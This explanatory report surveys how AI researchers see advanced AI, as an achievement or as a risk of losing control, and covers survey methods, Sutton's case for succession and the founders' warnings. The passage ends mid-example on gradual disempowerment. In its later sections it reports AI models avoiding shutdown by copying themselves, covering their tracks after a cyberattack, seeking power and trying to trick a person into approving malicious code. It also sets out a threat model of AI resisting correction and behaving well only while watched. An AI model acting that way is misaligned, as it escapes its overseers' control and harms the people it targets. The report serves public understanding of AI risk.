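# How AI researchers see advanced AI: as a human achievement or as a risk of losing control

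## What the two views are and whose views are measured

In this report, advanced AI means artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Some AI researchers and engineers describe it as a success of human science, and others as a development that could take control of the future away from humans. Many hold both views, and some reject both, for instance because they think advanced AI is a long way off.

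Since 2016, survey teams have asked thousands of AI researchers how they see advanced AI. Sociologists have studied the field, and employees of the leading AI companies have signed public letters. The results can look contradictory, often because the studies asked different questions or different people.

### The two framings

People who see advanced AI as an achievement treat it mainly as something to welcome or take pride in. Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that finding out what intelligence is amounts to "a great success for science".

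The other view sees advanced AI as a risk of losing control, meaning that humans could no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. If an AI system recommends the wrong medicine but the hospital can still switch it off, humans have not lost control in this sense. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models) warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

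People who worry about losing control of AI fear it could end in disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future. This could happen suddenly or gradually, with or without extinction. "Existential risk" is a broader term that covers extinction and any similarly permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

### Two questions, four answers

The first framing answers the question "is this a success?" and the second answers "will humans stay in charge?" One is a judgement about the worth of a piece of work and the other is a prediction, so a person can say yes to the first and no to the second without any contradiction. Four invented respondents show the possible combinations:

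- Ana uses AI to predict the shapes of proteins. She thinks it is one of the great works of science and expects it to remain a tool that people direct. (Success, and humans stay in charge.)
- Ben trains large models at a frontier laboratory. He is proud of what his team has built, and he thinks a later version may well slip out of anyone's control. (Success, but humans do not stay in charge.)
- Chloe studies language and computation. To her, today's systems are oversold statistics, and the harm comes from the companies that use them to cut jobs. Humans will stay in charge, though perhaps the wrong ones. (No success, and humans stay in charge.)
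- Dev works on AI safety. He sees no achievement in building machines that nobody understands, and he expects them to take over. (No success, and humans do not stay in charge.)

Sutton also fits Ben's combination of views, though he is quite unlike Ben. He thinks succession, in which AI replaces humans as the leading form of intelligence, is inevitable, and he encourages people to feel good about it. A questionnaire with a single scale from optimist to pessimist would put Ben and Sutton far apart, although they make much the same prediction.

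People also rarely answer with a simple yes or no. Somebody who gives disempowerment a 10% chance expects humans to stay in charge but may still worry about it a great deal. Researchers who study attitudes call people "ambivalent" when they see both high benefits and high risks, which is different from being unsure. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that classed 41% of AI scientists as ambivalent.

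### Who counts as an AI researcher

The phrase "AI researchers think" can refer to several groups of people, who overlap only in part.

Forecasting surveys usually reach authors at leading AI conferences. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could find who had published the year before at one of five large AI conferences or in one journal. This group includes doctoral students as well as heads of laboratories, but not people who publish only at AI ethics conferences. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised that omission in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

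In other samples, a large share of respondents are university scientists who apply AI in another field. For *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) searched a publication database for AI terms and surveyed the US-based authors. About 48% of respondents came from computer and information science, 28% from engineering and 19% from medical sciences (they could name more than one field). A doctor who trains software to read lung scans can therefore count as an "AI scientist" in this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed authors on the preprint server arXiv. Their sample includes social scientists who study AI, and 77% of respondents work in universities or research organisations.

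Surveys seldom single out the staff of frontier laboratories, who build the most capable systems and see them months before anyone else. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which covers a general sample of AI researchers, recommends that future studies focus on the people who develop frontier systems. Most of the evidence about their views currently comes from letters, interviews and leaks. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) later put the number above 1,300. These counts are hard to interpret because some colleagues who did not sign may disagree with the letter, while others may never have seen it.

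Safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI. Many work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers or users intend. People who think the danger is large have more reason to choose this work, which partly explains the high level of concern among safety researchers.

The last group is engineers, who build and run the systems. Many of them never write a paper, so a survey team that finds its respondents through publications will miss most engineers. The groups also overlap. For example, a safety researcher at Anthropic who publishes at a leading conference belongs to three of them.

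A small survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows how much the choice of group can matter. Field asked AI experts whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29. The average for the whole sample was 2.76, which is close to the academics' average because they made up two thirds of the sample, and it doesn't reflect the safety researchers' much stronger disagreement. The safety researchers' average is also uncertain because so few of them took part. They made up 9% of the 111 respondents, or about ten people, and all nine of the averages Field reports for them are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered.

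Groups can differ in their views for ordinary reasons. Laboratory staff have information that outsiders lack, and they earn their living from the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards people with a financial or political stake in what they assess. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away.

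Sometimes a result from one group of researchers also holds for another. When Grace and colleagues widened their survey from two venues to six, researchers who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. But this needs checking each time, and nobody has been able to check it properly for laboratory staff.

Reports about "experts" or "scientists" can also include people outside AI research. The panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mixes AI scientists with industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and 57.5% of its experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The journal *Nature* polled 1,907 scientists in general, and almost 48% of them felt negative about AI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*. These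 two numbers do not conflict, because different people answered different questions.

The surveys also differ in the kind of AI they ask about. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Field asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked about AGI but let each respondent decide what it meant.

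### Reading the numbers

Suppose ten researchers estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Four answer 1%, five answer 5% and one answers 90%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed from lowest to highest. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5% here, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers (119) divided by ten, or 11.9%, though nobody in the group gave an answer close to that. If the researcher who answered 90% had answered 10% instead, the mean would have been 3.9% and the median would still have been 5%.

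Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on one wording of the extinction question. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is raised by a minority who gave very high answers. That is a fault only if the reader doesn't want to know about that minority.

Suppose that the survey team had written to 100 researchers and only these ten replied, a response rate of 10%. If the other 90 found the whole subject silly and would all have answered 1%, the median for the full hundred would be 1% and the mean about 2%, so the published figures would be far too high. This is non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer differ in their views from people who do not. A low response rate does not prove that this bias exists. The 90 may have held the same mix of views as the ten, in which case their absence would not have distorted the results, but the ten answers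 alone cannot show which case is true.

Response rates in this field are low. Grace and colleagues received replies from 15% of the people they reached, Field from 10% and Bao from 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. But the 4,260 responses they analysed came from only about 4% of the researchers they invited.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions Grace and colleagues sent him and declined to answer because many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. Mitchell did not reply. She says she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspects that junior people are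 more likely to answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of conference authors from 2019, gives her guess some support. Its respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it) and were more likely to work in universities than non-respondents, although the survey team saw no worrying level of bias overall.

Survey teams can limit the problem. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague, so that people could not decide whether to take part based on the topic, and offered $50 for taking part. They later looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. A vague invitation cannot prevent people from opening the survey and then leaving, as Dietterich did. Bao compared people who answered at once with people who answered only after reminders, assuming that late repliers resemble those who never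 reply. The two groups did not differ in age, gender or job title, though the last wave had more engineers and fewer social scientists than the first. Checks like these mostly compare what kind of people replied and when, so the opinions of those who never replied remain unknown.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now do some of what these surveys treated as distant. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and that an unreleased OpenAI model has helped to prove results on hundreds of other problems. In 2023, the combined forecast of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving problems in the same class as the Riemann hypothesis within 27 years.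 In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

Fortune reports that models in internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI took real-world actions that nobody had approved, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between what AI can do and what humans can control is widening dangerously fast. The surveys closed in April 2022 (Bao), October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) and July 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues), so their respondents had seen none of this when they answered.

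## The case for pride in advanced AI, including AI that replaces humans

Researchers who take pride in advanced AI do so for at least three reasons. Some see it as a tool that will improve human lives. Others see it as a scientific achievement, because building a mind is a way to find out how minds work. A smaller group welcomes AI as humanity's successor. If humans lost control of AI, the first group's hope would fail, but the scientific discovery would still be valid, and people who want a successor might not consider the loss of control a bad outcome.

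### The tool and the prize

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described AI as a tool for human welfare in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The essay proposes using AI to revitalise democracy, for instance by gathering citizens' opinions and helping them find common ground. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Amodei says this clearly implies that humans go on making the political decisions. He calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea", but thinks letting it design a cancer drug or write a whole program is often, though not always, worth doing.

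This seems to be the usual kind of optimism inside frontier laboratories. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed their researchers off the record, told the 80,000 Hours podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that many hope for an end to disease, much cheaper goods and an income for everyone without work. But most people Sun knows in the industry also expect mass job losses within a few years, and she said a 10% chance that AI kills everyone is "not an uncommon belief" among laboratory researchers.

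This hope depends on people being able to keep directing a tool far more capable than they are. Mowshowitz doubts they can. The only plan he knows of that would keep AI from taking charge, and would not be at least as bad, is not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field). Amodei partly agrees. He says AI that builds the next generation of AI might improve faster than anyone can control, and that limits may be necessary. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wants a technology that gives all humans more agency, but in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* he says the industry will probably have to leave its "default path" to get there.

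The scientific case for pride depends much less on what happens in the future. Richard Sutton told the University of Alberta's magazine that AI is "maybe the greatest scientific prize of all time", because it would show in outline how a mind works. He compared it with Darwin's discovery of how evolution works. On this view, AI is valuable mainly because it helps us understand humanity, not because of the machines it produces.

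But people can build a thing without understanding it. Sutton told Patel that parents make intelligent beings without knowing how intelligence works, whereas designers of AI will know. Patel spoke of entities "we don't fully understand", which is more accurate for today's large language models, since engineers train these models rather than designing their behaviour piece by piece. Sutton might not object, because he thinks language models are a dead end and so, for him, most of the achievement is still to come.

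### From Moravec to Sutton

The idea of AI as offspring predates today's AI laboratories. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the fact that humans pass on both genes and culture. Culture was once stored only in people's heads, but more and more of it is now in libraries and computers, and machines do a growing share of the work of maintaining it. Moravec argued that machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and that culture can then continue without human biology. He called this a "genetic takeover". The human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he insisted that this was not oblivion. At the end of the book, he argued for helping the process along.

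Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold rise in computer power during the 1990s could bring them to the level of reptiles, and he expected robots that learn like mammals within half a century.

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children." He took the phrase "mind-children" from Moravec, but his argument began with old age and death. He also argued that human brains are too slow, citing experiments in which nobody could learn and retain more than about two bits of information per second for any extended period. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day over 100 years would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held at the time. Minsky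 proposed adding to the brain and then replacing it part by part, until people had turned themselves into machines. He wrote that artificial minds might think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute would feel like a year.

Moravec and Minsky both used the metaphor of "mind-children", but in different ways. In Moravec's account, machines outcompete human genes. Minsky saw no sense in talking of "us" and "them", because the people and the machines would be the same individuals at different times. Someone who replaces worn parts of her brain over 50 years has not obviously lost control to anyone. Minsky did leave open who would decide how many mind-children to make and what they should know. When he tried out his ideas in informal polls of several groups, he was amazed that at least three quarters of the audience thought human lives were already too long, while his scientist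 friends wanted to live for centuries.

Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark described the conversation in a book, and Landymore retells it in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

Sutton has argued for this view most explicitly. He expects either AI or AI-augmented humans to succeed today's humans, which allows for both Moravec's story and Minsky's. He divides the history of the universe into four great stages: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed things. In his account, plants, animals and people are replicators, which copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas designed minds could be changed on purpose and could design others.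 In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

### Four steps to succession

Sutton laid out his reasons for calling succession inevitable in the interview with Patel. He gave the same four points in a keynote speech in Shanghai, which the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports:

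1. No government or organisation directs humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion. Each premise is a claim about how the world is or will be, so evidence can count for or against it.

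There is plainly no single authority today, but Sutton's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that people will never coordinate well enough to hold back. People can coordinate without a world government, as rival states have done by signing arms treaties. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, which should make agreement easier. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all called for slower development, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026).

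A call for a slowdown does not mean one will happen, and Sutton could cite the reactions as evidence. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said only China would gain. Chinese state media accused Amodei of Cold War tactics.

The AI Futures Project, a group of researchers who write scenarios about AI, describes what real coordination might involve in its plan, "AI 2040: Plan A". According to a summary by the Japanese technology site ITmedia, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause work on new models, and by 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that oversees development. The consortium holds AI at the level of top human experts through 2039, and lifts the limit only once researchers can verify that an AI is honest and altruistic. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast, so it is little evidence of how likely such an agreement is. But it does show that there are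 options even without a world government.

Sutton's own advice also fits badly with this step, because people would have no need to resist centralised control if it could never come about. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a speech in Edmonton in which he criticised letters calling for a pause and proposals to limit computing power. In Singapore a few weeks later, he urged people to resist calls for centralised control, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

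Another difficulty is that believing superintelligence is inevitable may help to make it so. Sun found that many laboratory researchers reason that somebody will build it anyway, so it might as well be them. If everyone in the race thinks this, nobody stops. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that participants in a 2023 panel with Sutton agreed that progress can look inevitable when it isn't, and that individual decisions can change its course.

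**Researchers will work out intelligence.** This claim is hard to dispute because it sets no deadline. Sutton had put the chance of something like AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, and progress since then has made the claim look safer. But succession does not strictly require researchers to understand intelligence, since power could pass to machines that work very well but that nobody understands. Humanity would then have a successor without the scientific achievement that is one of Sutton's main grounds for pride.

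**They will not stop at human level.** The record supports Sutton on the technical part of this claim, since game-playing programs kept improving after they caught up with people. AlphaGo could beat any human Go player, and Patel pointed out that its successor AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time. But laboratories or governments could also choose to stop or wait if they can agree on limits, so this step is only as strong as the claim that they can't coordinate. Wang has asked the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

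Sutton argues that power flows to the most intelligent. The best evidence is humans' power over other animals. Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good worried about much the same premise decades ago. The pattern is much weaker within human societies. The people who command armies or own the most land are seldom the cleverest, because law, inheritance, votes and loyalty also decide who holds power. This does not refute Sutton, because the gap in intelligence between two people is tiny compared with the one he expects between people and superintelligence. But it suggests that institutions might slow or redirect the flow of power.

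At the 2023 panel, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objected that history contains almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said his aim was to avoid dominance. This offers little reassurance, because humans have wiped out many species without intending to, usually by taking the land they lived on.

Calling succession "inevitable" also ignores how the uncertainty in each step compounds. Suppose a reader gives the first step a probability of 80%, the second 95%, the third 90% and the fourth 80%, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 55%. These numbers are invented, and succession might still happen another way if one of the steps failed. Still, someone can find every step likely and conclude that succession is a serious possibility, with odds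 close to even, rather than a certainty.

### Why "inevitable" does not mean "good"

Even if all four steps hold, they don't by themselves justify pride. The sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody looks forward to that just because it will happen.

Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, although three months earlier, in Singapore, he had said that AI would be an "unalloyed good" for the world. His prediction that succession will happen does not by itself show that we should be proud of it, so he also relies on claims about what is valuable.

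One argument is that people should set aside their human perspective and take the point of view of the universe, from which the move to designed minds is a great transition. This doesn't explain why a universe with designed minds is better than one without them. Landymore notes that people who argue this way treat humans as expendable but also give them a special role in the cosmos as a stepping stone. They still need to explain why anyone would have a duty to play that role. Sutton's answer seems to be that what matters is how interesting the universe is. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay in which he says that humans are its most interesting part for now. If they were really holding the universe back, he thinks their extinction "would be OK". Readers who don't value the universe by how interesting it is have no reason to accept that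 conclusion.

He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have had every reason to be sick of the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting them. This seems right, because dissatisfaction is a reason to look for something better but very little evidence that a particular replacement is better.

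Pride in AI is slightly odd if AI would have arrived whatever anyone did, because it is not clear who deserves the credit. Such pride can still make sense, since scientists take pride in discoveries that a rival would have made a year later. But they are proud of having done the work well, and for AI that would include how safely they did it.

### Sutton's replies to people who want control

Most people who accept some of this argument still want humans to keep hold of the technology. Sutton has three main answers to them.

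He prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people and machines pursue different goals and both gain from dealing with each other. He sees cooperation as the source of everything good and thinks that calls for safety are often really calls for central control, which a government can abuse. He would rather change the environment AIs operate in so that it makes sense for them to cooperate. In 2023 he suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, though not, for example, self-driving cars.

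The worry about authoritarian control is reasonable, and many people who fear advanced AI share it. Sutton admits that humans often "suck" at cooperation, but his own fourth step raises a deeper problem. Two parties cooperate reliably when each has something the other needs, as a baker and a customer do, or can at least make trouble if the other cheats. If nearly all resources and power have passed to superintelligent machines, it is hard to see what people would have to offer. They would be relying on the machines' goodwill, which is what alignment researchers are trying to secure.

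Sutton also says that AIs can be our offspring if we choose to see them that way. He asked the Wall Street Journal's essayist whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* on Overcoming Bias, arguing that AIs are literally our descendants. In his general version of Darwin's theory, a descendant is any later thing that inherits features from an earlier one, through genes or culture. He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, and that AIs are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can.

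Hanson may well be right about the word. One of his readers replied that people rarely care about descendants as such and are attached instead to particular human beings and to humanity. Patel objected that a future generation could be human and still be terrible, as the Nazis were. He added that good parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to teach them honesty and decency, and that this might be a sensible target for AI too. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. He then partly agreed with Patel, saying that people should also try to make change voluntary rather than impose it.

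That last remark is a bigger problem for him than any of the objections. Billions of people do not want a successor, and succession cannot be both inevitable and dependent on their consent.

His remaining answer is the title of his interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. He told Patel that most people have no say over nuclear weapons or what their governments do, so they should put their efforts into their own lives and families, which they can control much better. This is a fair description of one person's position, but humans still make the decisions that most people have no part in, and those decision-makers depend on others to pay taxes, work and fight. A ruler with a robot army would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire, so people with little control today still have some to lose.

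### Welcoming a successor on conditions

Faggella, an AI market researcher, also wants a successor, but he is more selective. He says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it determine the future of life in place of humanity. He has no interest in AI that remains a tool forever. About 100 guests attended his symposium on the idea, according to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

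In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as humanity's successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and kept art, science, philosophy and curiosity alive. He notes that today's systems have nothing like the brain waves that seem closely linked to consciousness in humans. Science may survive in any case, because even a machine that cared only about making paperclips would study physics to make them better, but it wouldn't necessarily write music.

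Conditions like these answer the objection that not all replacements are equally good. They also make the position harder to combine with Sutton's argument. Somebody has to test AIs for consciousness, which nobody knows how to do with confidence, and hold back any that fail. Holding them back takes the kind of coordination that Sutton's first step is supposed to rule out. And if power goes to the most intelligent, it goes to them even if they don't meet other conditions, such as liking music.

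A related idea is "handover", in which humans survive but AI directs society. People often confuse it with succession. Teslo (2026) distinguishes the two in *Handing over humanity*, and describes a man at one of the large laboratories who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not what he preferred but was much better than everyone dying. She often hears similar views in San Francisco. People who say this are resigned to losing control rather than proud of it.

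### How common is the wish for a successor?

No survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether they would welcome AI replacing humans. The evidence consists of impressions, mostly from people in San Francisco's AI circles.

Observers broadly agree that these views are uncommon. Sun calls "successionist-lite" views niche and does not think most laboratory staff hold them. But some prominent people in AI have told her that they don't mind whether humans stay in control, or would prefer that AI made the decisions. One said he was more worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. Teslo also thinks few people favour succession. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal's essayist that few people believe humans should get out of the way, but that those who do are in very influential positions.

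These accounts don't show what percentage of AI researchers hold this view. Sun, Teslo and Lanier may have heard from some of the same people, and people at parties say things to be provocative, as Qureshi suggested and Sun partly accepted. People who attend Faggella's events don't necessarily share his views. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to one and told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

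Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believe humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputes this portrayal, and Amodei flatly rejects the idea in his own statement. Even if the report is accurate, it concerns an unknown number of people at one company.

A survey measuring this view would need careful wording. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in the technology industry want "posthumans" to take over from our species but reject AI successors, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. They would say no if asked whether they support AI replacing humanity, but yes if asked about humanity's next stage.

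Some answers would be hard to classify even then. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans. But Musk has also backed technology that links brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI.

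## The case that humans could lose control, and the researchers who reject it

People who would welcome an AI successor and people who dread one often agree about where the technology is heading. Their shared prediction is about as old as AI research. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all made versions of it before 1966, when beating its programmer at checkers was a good result for a learning machine.

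### What the founders expected

In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to a society in Manchester, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines and asked what would happen next. He argued that the machines would soon surpass human minds, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

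Turing gave another warning that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). He thought that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", whereas Sutton looks forward to the same event with pride.

Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worried more about speed. To stop a machine in time, an operator needs a way to intervene and must also know that something is wrong. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) compares an operator without that knowledge to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people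 who use such machines had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His evidence from actual machines was thin. Checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he concluded that they had escaped their makers' complete control, though they had done so only within the game.

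Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, made the argument that many people still use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

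That sentence describes the greatest achievement in the history of engineering and then how it could go wrong. The condition is also odd, because people would already have to trust the machine before they could rely on it to tell them how to control it.

Good never settled on one view. He wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". His 1965 paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". Journalists still put both views in one sentence. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, call AI a great advance in human achievement that some people fear could wipe out humanity.

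### The sudden route

Researchers now describe two main ways in which humans could be disempowered. In the sudden one, a capable AI system pursues aims that conflict with human ones and resists correction. "Aims" here means the outcomes that the system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not it has any feelings about them. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train a system, and its aims come out wrong. They may have described the task badly, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, or the training may have produced aims that nobody intended.
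2. The system can make long plans. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and almost none is reachable by a system that somebody has switched off.
3. Correction would change the system's aims, so it resists correction, or behaves well for as long as people are watching.
4. It becomes more capable than the people and tools that are supposed to contain it, perhaps by improving itself.
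5. By the time people notice, they can no longer stop it.

None of these steps requires malice. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paper clips as possible turns all the matter on Earth, including people, into paper clips.

The first step is the least controversial, since software regularly does what its instructions say rather than what its users meant. The second and third have some evidence behind them. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal explainer from September 2026, reports that AI models in laboratory studies have learned power-seeking behaviour and have tried to avoid shutdown, for instance by copying themselves to another server. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer took control of servers and tried to cover their tracks. In a British government test, Anthropic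 agents tried to trick a real person into approving malicious code.

People disagree about what these incidents show. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) blames the humans in charge for encouraging the behaviour and then not paying attention. Anthropic's own assessment of the British test gives this some support, because the test ran with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. But the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, replayed it and reported in October 2026 that the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Careless supervision gave the agents the opportunity but doesn't explain why they used it in that way.

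There is no comparable evidence for the last two steps, since people eventually stopped the agents in every known case. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about this route for years, told AFP that the existential fears do not concern current systems. He added that human misuse is the bigger risk for the next year or two, according to the AFP report carried in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

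People who expect extinction also need to explain how software could kill everyone. Russell suggests that an AI might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says an AI could trick a person into building a virus for it. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon and has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would more likely fail, because the temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all have to be right. He argues that if it were easy to design custom molecules, it would also be easy to design drugs. The security researcher Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the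 climate. They could not rule out that any of the three could cause extinction, but found that all of them need human action and that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints.

Russell answers that chimpanzees probably couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out. This is a fair reason not to take much comfort from being unable to think of a method. It also makes the claim very hard to test, which bothers Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, who told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to being proved or disproved. But her objection applies mainly to extinction. An AI that controlled power grids and banks could take decisions away from people without using a virus, and researchers can test whether people can keep control of a particular system.

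### The gradual route

A sudden loss of control requires an AI that disobeys, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could also lose their influence gradually, even if every AI system does as it is told.

They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy and partly, though less visibly, because these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology that kills off its believers disappears. If AI does the work instead, institutions can function without people and are under less pressure to look after them.

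Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their citizens, and which tend to depend less on their citizens' consent. AI could have a similar effect. For example, a hypothetical country taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%, and before AI, wages make up 60% of its economy, about the share in the United States. AI then triples the country's output and takes over most of the jobs.

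| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 24 | 12 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 54 |
| Total tax | 32 | 66 |
| Share of tax from wages | 75% | 18% |

At first this looks like good news. The government can pay out 30 in benefits and still have 36 left, which is more than its previous budget. Households used to keep 36 of their wages after tax. Now they keep 18 and receive 30 in benefits, which gives them 48, a third more than before.

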